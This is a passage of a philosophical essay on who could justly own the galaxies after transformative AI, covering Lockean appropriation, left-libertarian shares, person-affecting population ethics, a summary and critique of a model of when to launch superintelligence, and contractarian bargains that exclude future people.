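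It is unclear how much of something unowned a person can claim by working on part of it. Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known modern defence of libertarianism, imagines pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea so that its molecules spread evenly through the water, and asks whether he would then own the sea or have wasted his juice. He also asks what an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars would own: the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. Supply Side Liberal's *John Locke on How Things That Are No One's Property Become Someone's* (2017) gives a modest answer. If a private company founded the first lasting community on Mars, other people would almost certainly treat the company as owning the site and a few kilometres around it that the community regularly used.

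Consider two companies that want Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, which is about 2.5 million light years away. One of them files a claim at an office in Geneva and sends nothing. The other launches a probe, which lands on an asteroid over two million years later and begins to make copies of itself. (Both would face the 1967 Outer Space Treaty's ban on appropriation, which, according to Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights*, almost everyone takes to cover individuals as well as states.)

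On Locke's theory, the company in Geneva owns nothing, since it has done no work on any part of the galaxy, while its rival owns an asteroid. Over millions of years the copies might transform every star in Andromeda, and the company could then claim them all, because Locke held that the turf his servant cut belonged to him. But a servant has agreed to work for his master. If the AI systems running the probes are persons who never agreed to work for the company, their labour belongs to them. Nearly all of them would come into existence after the transition, so Locke's theory could give Andromeda to future people.

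Some philosophers would drop the labour requirement. In *Left-Libertarianism*, Vallentyne (2012) thinks that a person need only claim an unowned resource and leave a fair share for others. On this view, the filing in Geneva might be valid, and it would then have priority over a probe that set out later. In *Who Owns the Moon*, Rebecca Lowe proposes a scheme inspired by Locke, in which people could earn exclusive use of plots on the Moon if this served certain moral aims. Tony Milligan argues in the same work that the solar system is too different from Earth for Locke's framework to apply.

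### What a claimant must leave for others

If a claim made from Earth can be enough to establish ownership, who owns the universe depends almost entirely on how much one claimant may take. A few libertarians, including Murray Rothbard and Jan Narveson, accept no limit. On their view, the first company to file a claim to the whole reachable universe might own all of it, if filing counted as taking possession. Steiner and Vallentyne reject this view because it would let one person appropriate the entire world and leave everyone else in misery.

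Nozick keeps a weak limit, under which people may take an unowned thing as long as nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed unowned. In his example, a man violates the limit by taking the only waterhole in a desert and charging whatever he likes. The filing in Geneva would make hardly anyone worse off for two million years, because nobody could reach Andromeda before then. Eventually a traveller might arrive and find that she had to pay to settle there. The company would then have to make up her loss, but no more. If an unowned star would have given her 100 good years, and the company could use the same star to support billions of people, the company would owe her the equivalent of the 100 years and could keep everything else. Vallentyne objects that this sets the payment too low, since there is little reason for the first claimant to keep all the surplus.

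Even her 100 years are doubtful, because the claim affected who was born. Without it she would probably not exist, so she can hardly say that it left her worse off. Read strictly, Nozick's proviso may therefore protect almost nobody in the far future. Steiner and Vallentyne recognise the general problem but set it aside.

A stronger limit would require claimants to leave everyone enough for a decent life. Living people could then keep most of the endowment if future people were few enough, or needed little enough, to live decently on the rest. Vallentyne thinks this limit still lets claimants take too much. If there is enough for everyone to have a fabulous life, it seems unfair for one person to take enough for an even more fabulous life and leave the others with only enough for a decent one.

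### Whether latecomers gain

Many philosophers have thought that nobody can satisfy Locke's own proviso. Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that there are only finitely many things in the world, so every taking leaves less for those who arrive later. Schmidtz, in *The Institution of Property*, replies that taking land reduces the amount left to claim but can greatly increase the amount that people can own. Owners have a reason to make their land productive and to trade what it yields. The English colonists who settled Jamestown in 1607 got there early, and even the poorest people in America today can expect to live several decades longer than they did. If anyone deserves compensation, Schmidtz concludes, it is those who came first. (He defends only the taking of unowned land, not its seizure from people who already live there.)

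Leaving a resource unowned can also ruin it. On reefs in the Philippines and Tonga, some fishermen began pouring bleach into the water, which suffocated the fish and killed the coral. A fisherman who refused would not have saved the reef for his children, because someone else would have bleached it. Schmidtz therefore thinks that when a resource is scarce, Locke's proviso requires people to take control of it, rather than merely permitting them to. He also favours counting people not yet born among the "others" for whom enough must remain.

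The best argument for letting living people divide up the galaxies early is that it could prevent a wasteful race. Stars can't be depleted the way fisheries can, but rival settlers might burn enormous amounts of matter and energy to reach each galaxy first, unless galaxies were assigned from Earth before anyone launched a probe. Schmidtz's argument may therefore favor a decree over a race, although Locke's favors the race. Schmidtz cites the legal scholar Carol Rose for the view that a rule of first possession encourages discovery and reduces disputes, as long as claimants give the world clear notice. A public register would provide that notice, but it would not encourage much discovery, since people already know where the galaxies are.

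But preventing a race requires only that somebody control access. Schmidtz says it is secondary whether the fishermen protect their reef as individuals or as a group. A body that held galaxies for future people could keep rivals out just as well as a private owner.

Latecomers would also probably do worse in space than they did in America. The Jamestown colonists died and their land passed to other people, but people who use AI to extend their lives might still own their galaxies in a billion years. Trade would be slow, since a message to Andromeda and its reply take five million years, and the expansion of space will eventually cut most clusters of galaxies off from one another. A lack of new technology may matter even more. Latecomers on Earth have benefited from centuries of invention, but by the time anyone settles a distant galaxy there may be little left to invent. If so, an owner who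 uses up a star's fuel leaves future people with less energy and no better way of using what remains.

### Equal shares of what nobody made

Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people own themselves, but they hold that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. They think a person may take an unowned star without asking anyone, which matters because nobody can ask people who do not exist yet. But if she takes more than her share, she owes compensation to those who have less.

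Advocates measure the shares differently. Hillel Steiner, following the nineteenth-century economist Henry George, gives each person an equal part of the value of all natural resources. Each share could be an unconditional grant of capital, as Steiner (2009) envisages in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, rather than actual stars. Michael Otsuka wants people to have equal opportunities for wellbeing, so someone born with a serious disability would receive more. Vallentyne sides with Otsuka, because equal shares of land and minerals could still leave some people with wonderful prospects and others with miserable ones.

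Right-libertarians question whether everyone has an original equal right to the earth. A contributor to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* (2012) argues that nobody has given a plausible argument for such a right, and that its defenders struggle to explain what an equal share would be. Left-libertarians usually answer the first objection by saying that no human made the earth, so being first to claim part of it is mostly luck. This answer is at least as good for galaxies. But equal shares of galaxies would be harder to measure. Vallentyne values a resource by what it would fetch in a competitive market or auction, and almost all the people who might bid for Andromeda do not exist yet.

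### Whether the unborn are among the sharers

Left-libertarians disagree about whether future people have rights now. On the traditional libertarian view, rights protect a person's choices, so only those who can make choices have them. Steiner took this position in *An Essay on Rights* (1994) and denied that future people have rights against the living. On Vallentyne's later view, rights also protect interests, although a person's choices come first. Future people will have interests, so on this view they can have rights now. Their joint paper tests the traditional view with the case of someone who sets a bomb today that will kill a person who comes into existence tomorrow. On that view she has no rights when he sets it, but it is hard to believe that he does not wrong her.

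Suppose first that the unborn have no rights. Living people could then divide the galaxies among themselves, about 2.4 each, but they might not be able to keep them all. Once new people exist they can make choices, so they have rights, including a right to an equal share. Steiner and Vallentyne give the example of ten people who divide natural resources worth 90 units, so that each may hold nine. If twenty more people arrive while the first ten are still alive, everyone's share falls to three, and the first ten must give up the excess or pay for it. Similarly, each person's 2.4 galaxies would fall to 1.2 when the population doubled, and would keep shrinking as it grew.

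The choice view therefore helps living people most if they die before future people arrive, because their lives then never overlap with those of anyone who has a right to complain. If they live for millions of years, they will overlap with an enormous number of newcomers and have to share with all of them.

Otsuka's version has a similar weakness. According to a reviewer in the Mises Review, he allows people only a "lifetime leasehold" on natural resources and whatever they make from them, so that later generations have the same chances. On Earth, this returns everything to the common pool within about a century. But someone who lives for ten billion years could hold a lease on a star until it burns out, unless newcomers can reclaim part of it during that person's life.

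If the unborn do have rights, living people may use only the share that would be theirs if everyone who will ever exist were already present. The size of that share depends on whether equality holds between generations or between individuals. Axel Gosseries, a Belgian philosopher, tentatively suggests that each generation may use an equal part, whatever its size. If there were a million generations, living people could use 20,000 galaxies, or about 240,000 stars per person. Steiner and Vallentyne reply that justice is owed to individuals, so a generation of ten people should get half as much as a generation of twenty. On their view, with more than 10²⁵ future people for each person now alive, the living would together be entitled to less than one part in 10²⁵ of the endowment.

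The people alive when transformative AI arrives could try to justify using more of the universe by pointing to the technology they leave behind. Steiner and Vallentyne accept that knowledge and inventions can make up for natural resources that people have used. But if later generations would have developed AI within a century anyway, getting it earlier does not make up for the loss of many galaxies.

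A much larger claim for the living comes from Steiner and Vallentyne's treatment of parents. If two people have 30 units each and one deliberately creates a third person, Steiner and Vallentyne argue that the parent must provide the newcomer's share by giving up all 30 units. The other person keeps her 30, because someone else's decision to have a child should not reduce what she is entitled to. If the third person had appeared through natural forces, all three would have had 20.

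Most future people will exist because someone chose to create them, particularly if they are digital minds. Under this rule, newcomers would get their shares from their creators, and a living woman who created nobody could keep her 2.4 galaxies. But Steiner and Vallentyne consider only one person with one chance to create one other, and they add that everyone else must provide for the newcomer if the parent cannot. A man who creates a trillion digital minds could not give each of them 2.4 galaxies, so other people, including the woman, would have to provide most of their shares. To keep her galaxies, she would need the power to stop him from creating so many.

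## Views on which existing people count first

Suppose a living woman keeps her 2.4 galaxies by stopping others from creating new people. Whether anything is lost depends on whether it is good to create happy people. Many philosophers with person-affecting views deny that this is good in itself, because they think one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. If they are right, it may be no loss if people never fill the universe, and living people might conclude that they can use the universe as they please.

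### Making people happy

Critics of utilitarianism used to object that it would oblige people to have as many children as they could, so long as the children's happiness exceeded their misery. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, answered that a moral reason to do something has to come from a change in somebody's happiness. A couple who decide against having a child have not failed to make anyone happier, and if they do have a child who is happy, she is not happier than she was before, because she did not exist then.

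Narveson gives the example of a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise. The king plans to annex a city of extremely happy Martians. This will raise the average, but no existing Fervian will be any happier, so Narveson thinks the king has tricked his subjects by changing whom the word "Fervians" covers. He would presumably object in the same way to a promise that humanity will become far happier once it has filled the galaxies with happy people.

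Narveson does allow for indirect effects. If a couple knew that their son would bring peace to the world, the benefit to other people would be a reason to have him. He also thinks people have a duty not to conceive a child who would be miserable. On his account, an act breaks a duty only if it wrongs someone. Conceiving a miserable child wrongs that child, but a couple who decline to conceive a happy child wrong no one, because the child never exists. Greaves's *Population axiology* quotes Narveson's 1973 slogan for the position: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

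### Who exists already

The slogan does not settle which people morality is supposed to make happy. The Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics* (2014) introduces Linda, who would have been born if Lucia and Leo had had a child together. They never meet, so Linda never exists. She is a merely possible person, meaning someone whose existence depends on what people do now. Greaves, in *Week 3*, a set of notes for an Oxford class, defines three ways of leaving people like Linda out:

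- Presentism counts only the people who exist now. Its defenders think of morality as a kind of club whose members are one's contemporaries.
- Necessitarianism counts only the people who will exist whichever of the available options anyone chooses.
- Actualism counts everyone who ever actually exists, including people whose existence results from the choice itself. It leaves out only those who, like Linda, never exist at all.

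The total view, by contrast, ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being and ignores whether people exist already.

Suppose the 8.2 billion living people have to choose between two policies. Under policy A, they get 100 units of well-being each, and nobody comes after them. Under policy B, they get 99 each, and a trillion happy people follow, with 50 each.

| View | Whose well-being counts | Total under A | Total under B | Better policy |
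|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Living people | 820 billion | 812 billion | A |
| Necessitarianism | Living people, since only they exist under both policies | 820 billion | 812 billion | A |
| Actualism, if people choose A | Living people | 820 billion | 812 billion | A |
| Actualism, if people choose B | Living people and the trillion | 820 billion | 50.8 trillion | B |
| Total view | Everyone | 820 billion | 50.8 trillion | B |

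Living people lose about 8 billion units in total under B, so on the total view B is better as long as each newcomer gets more than 0.0082 units. Presentists and necessitarians prefer A no matter how many newcomers there would be or how happy they were. They would still prefer A if each living person lost only a millionth of a unit under B.

For actualists, whichever policy people choose turns out to have been the better one, provided that never existing counts as zero well-being. That assumption is controversial. Greaves reports an argument by the philosopher John Broome that if living were better for a woman than never having lived, then never having lived would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no one for it to be worse for. One reply is to imagine a guardian angel who looks after the interests of a merely possible sister, and who would surely want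 her to exist if her life would be wonderful. An actualist who accepts Broome's argument can't say that B is better for any of the trillion, and can count only the loss to the living.

Under actualism, every option can also turn out to be wrong. In one of Greaves's examples, a man can keep his well-being at 10 or raise it to 11 by creating someone whose life is worth minus 100. If he keeps it at 10, the other person never exists, so he should have taken the extra unit. If he creates the person, their misery counts, so he should not have done it. Living people deciding what to do with the galaxies need to know which option is right before they act, and they may not be able to learn that from actualism.

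Necessitarianism has a different problem, because its verdict can depend on an option that nobody takes. Suppose a living group and a future group are the same size. The first policy gives the living 10 each and the future group 1 each. The second gives everyone 9. If those are the only options, the future group will exist either way, so a necessitarian counts both groups and prefers the second policy. Now add a third option, under which the future group never exists. Because that group's existence now depends on the choice, only the living count, and the necessitarian prefers the first policy, which gives them 10 each instead of 9. It is very hard to believe that living people could excuse themselves for leaving their successors with almost nothing by keeping open the option of having no successors.

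### Why almost nobody in the future is necessary

Narveson recalls that after his first paper, Derek Parfit asked what happens when a decision changes which children are born. A policy that settled who owns the galaxies would change so many births that after a few generations, none of the people alive would have existed without it. Philosophers call the difficulty this creates the non-identity problem.

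Suppose a government can spend resources or save them. If it spends, each living person gets 101 units and each person in the year 3000 gets 20. If it saves, each living person gets 100, and a different but equally large population in the year 3000 gets 80 each. Someone living on 20 units can't complain that the government should have saved, because she would then never have existed. Spending makes the living better off and nobody worse off. Parfit thought spending was still wrong, and just as wrong as it would have been if the same people existed either way.

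Presentists count only people who exist now, and necessitarians count only people who will exist whatever we decide. Both have to favour spending. The views differ in principle, since a girl due next month may be bound to exist whatever we decide but does not exist yet. But for decisions about the universe, both views cover the same people, apart from a few such pregnancies. On both views, one extra unit for each living person can therefore outweigh the interests of all future people.

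Both views also give no guidance on how future people should fare when the living are unaffected. Greaves imagines a choice between a future population in bliss and a different one in hell. Neither population includes anyone who exists now or who is necessary, so both views rank the two outcomes equally. Actualists can reject hell, because its inhabitants would count if people chose it. They have more trouble rejecting a population with dull lives barely worth living when the alternative is bliss. If people choose the dull lives, those who lead them count and the people who would have lived in bliss do not, so the choice looks correct.

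In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues that there are problems with every view on which people may create someone with a good life but never have to. A narrow version lets a couple have a child with a modest life instead of a different child with a splendid one, and Thornley argues that it leads to at least one of three implausible verdicts in an expanded version of that case. The problem for a wide version, which forbids that choice, is that the couple can reach the same outcome in two permissible steps, by having the child with the modest life and later declining to have the other. Thornley suggests that governments should probably do more to prevent human extinction.

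### From better outcomes to bigger shares

Suppose that presentism is true anyway and that A is better than B. It follows that living people do nothing wrong by having no successors, but not that they may keep the galaxies from any successors they do have. Which outcome is better is a separate question from what people may do to one another once an outcome has come about. Most of the people who will dispute the endowment with the living will in fact exist, because parents will want children and companies or individuals will create digital minds.

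Narveson's own argument doesn't give people alive now a prior claim. His general duties apply to every person, and he says explicitly that it makes no difference when someone is alive. If a man alive today makes a woman born in 2200 miserable, there is someone he has made miserable, so he has broken the duty not to inflict misery. Narveson compares having children with making promises. People must keep the promises they make, but they don't have to make as many as possible. A man who has made a trillion promises can't justify breaking them by pointing out that someone who has made none is free to spend his money.

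A defender of the living could reject this and fall back on the club of contemporaries. That view is agent-relative, meaning that what a person ought to do depends on who they are and when they live, much as a mother has special duties to her own children. But special duties have limits. A mother may spend her savings on her son's education when a stranger's son needs it more, though she may not take the other boy's inheritance. Whether using Andromeda is more like spending savings or taking an inheritance depends on who owns Andromeda, which presentism does not determine.

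Presentism does give living people some protection. *Repugnance and replacement*, an online essay on population ethics, points out that many theories in principle endorse killing humans, against their will, to replace them with beings who would be far better off, even if the humans would have had excellent lives. Even many person-affecting theories endorse this, though presentism and narrow forms of necessitarianism do not. The difference could matter a great deal if digital minds can get more well-being than humans from the same matter and energy. But a right not to be killed and replaced requires only enough resources for a person to go on living, which is much less than a galaxy.

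### A priority that runs out

A presentist's verdict also depends on the date. Suppose ten living people control 1,000 units of resources, and ninety newcomers will arrive in fifty years. Each extra unit does a person less good than the one before. Today only the ten count, so a presentist recommends a charter that gives them 100 units each. In fifty years all hundred people will exist, and if the ten have not used much by then, the same presentist will recommend ten units each, even if nobody has learned anything new or changed their values. A necessitarian reverses in the same way, since by then the ninety exist whatever anyone decides.

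The ten can keep their 100 units only if they make the charter irrevocable before the ninety arrive. A presentist today can't object, because the only people who lose are those who do not yet count. But people who expect the transition to lengthen their lives also expect to meet the newcomers. If they are still presentists then, they will count the newcomers too and think their own charter should be revoked.

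Suppose a couple with one son know that they will love a second child just as much once she is born. They could sign the house over to him now so that they can't change their minds later, but that would be strange, and their reason would be ugly. People do often bind themselves against their later preferences, as a smoker does by throwing away her cigarettes, but she thinks her later craving will be a mistake. The couple don't think that about their love for a daughter, and a presentist has no grounds for thinking it about counting the ninety.

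### Happy and miserable lives

Philosophers who share Narveson's intuition have mostly tried to keep it without ignoring anyone who will exist. They concentrate on the procreation asymmetry, the view that there is a strong moral reason not to create a life that would foreseeably not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living. Frick (2014) defends this view in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*.

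The idea that creating people is neutral is difficult to build into a complete theory. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, examines the difficulties of fitting it into three existing theories of welfare economics. He identifies one problem by a simple argument. Suppose that adding a woman with a well-being of 50 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and that adding her with 80 does too. Then the two additions must be equally good, although 80 is plainly better for her than 50. The usual reply is that the world with her can't be compared with the world without her, so adding her makes the world neither better, worse nor equally good. Greaves warns that too many outcomes may then be incomparable.

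Ralf Bader takes neutrality further than most, holding, according to Greaves, that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, however good or bad her life would be. He therefore has to base the duty not to create miserable people on principles about what people may choose, rather than on the claim that such people make the world worse. His version of utilitarianism compares outcomes that contain equal numbers of people, and it does not discount anyone for being born later or because their existence depends on the choice. A follower of Bader would tell the government to save, since the year 3000 has the same number of people either way and they are much better off if it saves. However, a follower could not rank A against B.

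Teruji Thomas, in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, addresses the problem that nobody knows in advance which lives will be good. According to the asymmetry, we have a reason to avoid creating bad lives but no matching reason to create good ones. Since almost any decision to have children carries some risk of a miserable life, this could seem to forbid having children at all. Thomas proposes principles that reduce any uncertain choice to choices without uncertainty, uses them to write out several complete theories of the asymmetry, and applies those theories to the risk of extinction.

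Theories like Bader's avoid the reversal in the case of the ten and the ninety. They count the ninety from the start, provided that the ninety will exist, so nothing changes when they arrive. But under these theories, living people may decline to have successors, yet have no priority over them once it is settled that there will be successors. This is a problem for people who want person-affecting ethics to support a large claim for the living, because presentism gives the living extra weight only until the newcomers arrive, and theories that avoid the reversal give them none.

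Other philosophers would give up the asymmetry. Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, thinks nobody has defended it successfully. He concludes that there is about as much reason to settle other planets with trillions of happy people as to prevent trillions of miserable lives.

### When existing people should launch superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is the fullest recent application of a person-affecting view to AI, though it concerns timing rather than property. Bostrom asks when people who care only about those who exist now should want superintelligence. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since 170,000 people already die every day. He sets aside future generations, digital minds with moral status, and other matters he calls "arcane".

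In his simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, an average person has about 40 years left, which is global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, people would live for about 1,400 more years on average. Because 40 years is about 3% of 1,400, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone immediately is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on how many years success would add. If people gained only 20 years, it would fall to one in three.

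Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the technology safer. Waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe, but every year about one person in 40 dies before the launch. If *p* is the risk today, *r* the rate at which it declines, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if that is negative. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives these delays:

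| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

Launching becomes best once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), regardless of the initial risk. That threshold is 69% when safety improves by 1% a year, 32% at 5%, 19% at 10% and about 3% at 50%. When safety improves slowly, the best launch is early and very dangerous, because most people would die before they benefited much from waiting.

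The later refinements change the delays more than the general pattern. People who care less about distant years should usually wait longer, though a large enough improvement in the quality of life after the launch reverses this. Bostrom also allows for people who value a tenth century of life less than a first. He takes a mild degree of caution from health economics, which in the simplest model would lower the limit only from 97% to about 93%. He rejects the idea that seventy years or so are enough for a full life, since the frailty and loneliness that make old age unattractive today would be gone.

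A more detailed model separates the time before the technology exists from a deliberate pause afterwards. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers have a real system to study, with progress very rapid for weeks or months and still fast for about another year. The best pause therefore often lasts a few months or years, and hurrying to reach that stage can be worthwhile. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests would let people launch earlier if the results are good and hold back if they are bad. Effective anti-ageing medicine could justify waiting for decades, because most people would survive the wait.

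People's interests also conflict. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch than young, comfortable people. Giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including secret military projects and a permanent ban, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

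The paper does not support a claim by living people to own galaxies, since if each lived 1,400 years, they would use far less than a single star. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that existing people might survive for aeons, in which case they could use more. The paper does show how much of the future a person-affecting view would let them risk. On that view, they would accept a risk of extinction just under 97% for a small gain in their own life expectancy, and the loss of everyone who might have followed would count for nothing.

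### Objections to the surgery

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this restriction to people alive today, which he finds very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. He says policymakers may read Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing ahead, and he accuses Bostrom of preparing to answer any complaint by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom conceded that people might well quote it that way. He said that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct, but that it was worth studying by itself because it could be part of a more plausible view.

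Häggström also complains that the paper measures welfare and mostly ignores what people want. Many living people care about what happens after their deaths, and he doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a step, and he notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom answered a similar complaint online by saying that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but may still want someone to work out the odds. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open who should make a decision that affects 8.2 billion people, many of whom would refuse the risk.

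One commenter in the same discussion proposed a different bargain. Instead of taking a 97% chance that everyone dies, humanity would kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The simplest model treats the two as equal. The second seems monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should find it less bad, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model was meant only to show that life expectancy would rise at risks of up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the numbers match, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances. Both points are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that the model leaves out.

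Another calculation by a commenter shows that the results are sensitive to even a modest concern for future people. It supposes that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people who care only about themselves would do best to launch after 8.8 years, when the risk is 32%. People willing to give up the 10% could wait almost 22 years, by which time the risk would be about 16%, or half as high.

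One commenter in the discussion worried that if the best delay under the model is three years today, it will be three years again next year, since a new set of living people will again have 40 years ahead of them. In the basic model this doesn't happen, because the risk will have fallen in the meantime, and the best delay gets a year shorter with every year that passes. But Bostrom describes a similar danger in a footnote. If the people with influence are always neither very old nor very sick, they may prefer to wait for decades, and when the date arrives a new cohort may have its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, though perhaps not if a single body controlled the launch.

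Other commenters said that Bostrom had treated death as the worst outcome, when being enslaved by a powerful few might be worse. They also said he had neglected other ways to save the living. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile, but he expected social resistance to cryonics and noted that anti-ageing medicine had advanced slowly.

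### What the public thinks

Bostrom and his critics also disagreed about how much most people care about future generations. Bostrom argued that governments act more as if they want to benefit their existing citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. A critic pointed to nuclear waste rules that cover hundreds of years into the future, and said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Another participant replied that falling birth rates and rising emissions suggest that people care little about posterity.

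Experiments give better evidence on the narrower question of whether people think creating someone is neutral. Lucius Caviola and colleagues ran nine of them with 5,776 participants for *Population Ethical Intuitions* (2022). On average, participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones, contrary to Narveson's slogan. They treated happiness and suffering differently, since they thought a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall. Their judgements were not always consistent. Some preferred to add suffering people to an even more miserable world because this raised average happiness, although the preference for greater total happiness became stronger when the researchers prompted participants to reflect.

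The results of an earlier study by Stefan Schubert, Caviola and Nadira Faber, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), are more favourable to the living. Its 2,507 participants, in Britain and the United States, compared a world without a catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most did not judge extinction uniquely bad, in the sense that going from 80% dead to everyone dead is a greater loss than going from no catastrophe to 80% dead. They seemed to focus on the people who would die. More of them judged extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, or when humanity would lose a very good future.

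Neither study asked people to divide resources between the living and those who come later. Someone can think it good to create a happy child and still believe that her neighbours come first, so the evidence against neutrality doesn't count against giving existing people priority. But the second study suggests that some of the preference for existing people comes from not having thought about anyone else.

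## Bargains among the living that leave future people out

Some defenders of the living appeal to mutual-advantage contractarianism rather than to whose well-being makes an outcome better. On this theory, justice is what self-interested parties able to help or harm one another would agree to. People who do not exist yet can neither help nor harm anyone, so if the theory is right, they have no place in the agreement and the living may divide the universe without them.

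### Why self-interested people would agree

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that rules of justice are useful only under certain conditions, which philosophers now call the circumstances of justice. John Rawls closely follows Hume's account in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. In Rawls's (1999) description, people live at the same time in the same territory, they want different things, and nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest. Resources are scarce enough to cause quarrels, but not so scarce that cooperation breaks down.

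Hume also imagined creatures who lived among humans but were too weak to resist them. He thought people ought to treat such creatures gently, as a matter of kindness rather than justice.

Thomas Hobbes explained in 1651 why even strong people should want rules. The weakest man can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help from others, so everyone has something to fear and would gain from peace.

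The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier developed these ideas into a theory of rational choice in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He begins with situations in which everyone ends up worse off because each person pursues their own interest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, they serve longer than if both had kept quiet. Gauthier argues that a rational prisoner would commit to silence if he had good reason to think the other had done the same. On this account, morality consists of the constraints that rational people would accept for such reasons.

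The agreement is hypothetical, so contractarians need not exclude small children or people in comas just because they cannot give express consent, as Eggers points out in *Applied ethics*. The main obstacle to including the unborn, who also cannot consent, is that the living would gain nothing from an agreement with them.

### Dividing 100 units

Suppose the universe is worth 100 units to two living groups, the easterners and the westerners. If they fail to agree, they will race for the galaxies, wasting 60 units and leaving the easterners with 30 and the westerners with 10. An agreement would save the 60 units, and it requires both groups, so they split the saving equally. The easterners get 30 + 30 = 60, and the westerners get 10 + 30 = 40.

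Gauthier's own rule gives the same answer. He first asks how much each side could claim without making the other prefer the race. The easterners could claim 90, which would leave the westerners their 10, and the westerners could claim 70. Each side then gives up the same fraction of the difference between its largest claim and what it would get without an agreement. If the easterners receive *x*, the westerners receive 100 − *x*, and

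(90 − *x*)/(90 − 30) = (70 − (100 − *x*))/(70 − 10).

This gives *x* = 60, so each side gives up half of what it could have hoped to gain.

The easterners get 20 units more than the westerners because they would have got 20 more in the race. Both groups therefore have a reason to strengthen their positions before they negotiate. Gauthier tries to limit this with his version of the Lockean proviso, which stops bargainers from counting what they could gain by making others worse off.

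A third group, the successors, will be born in 200 years and can't add to the 100 units or destroy any of them. Suppose someone proposes 55 units for the easterners, 35 for the westerners and 10 for the successors. The two living groups can each get five more by making a deal without the successors, who have no way to stop them. The living groups can split any share the successors are offered in the same way, even a thousandth of a unit.

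| Group | Units without an agreement | Units it adds by joining the others | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easterners | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Westerners | 10 | 70 | 40 |
| Successors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the saving of 60 three ways would give the successors 20. But the living groups have no self-interested reason to split it with people whose cooperation they don't need. (Bargains between moral views with different appetites for resources can leave everyone much better satisfied than this one, but they too need a bargainer on each side.)

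### The case for accepting zero

The theory's main attraction is that it explains why people would do what justice requires. Hume asked what use a theory of morals could be unless it showed that every duty it recommends is also in each person's true interest, and Gauthier opened an earlier article, *Morality and Advantage*, with that question. Moore explains in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality* that self-interest is an unproblematic motive, so if moral rules further people's interests, it is easy to say why people would follow them.

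The deal between the easterners and the westerners passes this test, because both would lose by going back to the race. A treaty that reserved 99 units for the successors would fail it. Each living group would get less than it could get from the race, and nobody else would be there to object if they abandoned the treaty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes that people are likely to be less reliable in meeting obligations to the remote future, partly because they have power over the people who will live then, who have none over them.

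The theory also avoids the puzzle of how someone who does not exist can have a claim. Its defenders can accept that future people's happiness matters and deny only that the living owe them a share as a matter of justice. If the easterners love their grandchildren, they can leave them as many of their 60 units as they like.

The same outlook appears in current arguments about AI. In an online exchange about relations between humans and AI systems, one commenter describes a moral code as something a group invents for the benefit of the whole group. A good code may sometimes demand sacrifices, but each member would have voluntarily agreed to it at some point in the past. For example, people who don't know whether they will be rich or poor have a reason to pledge to share, because going without help if poor would hurt them more than sharing would if rich. The commenter then accuses another participant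 of advocating a morality that benefits nobody who currently exists, and calls this a mistake or worse.

The other participant says they are more loyal to existing humans than to the human species with all its potential descendants, but rejects the idea that morality comes from bargaining. If it did, they add, living humans would have more reason to form a coalition with future AI systems than with their own descendants, because the AI systems are likely to be far more powerful. That would make bargaining theory an awkward basis for reserving the universe for living humans.

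### Living people with nothing to offer

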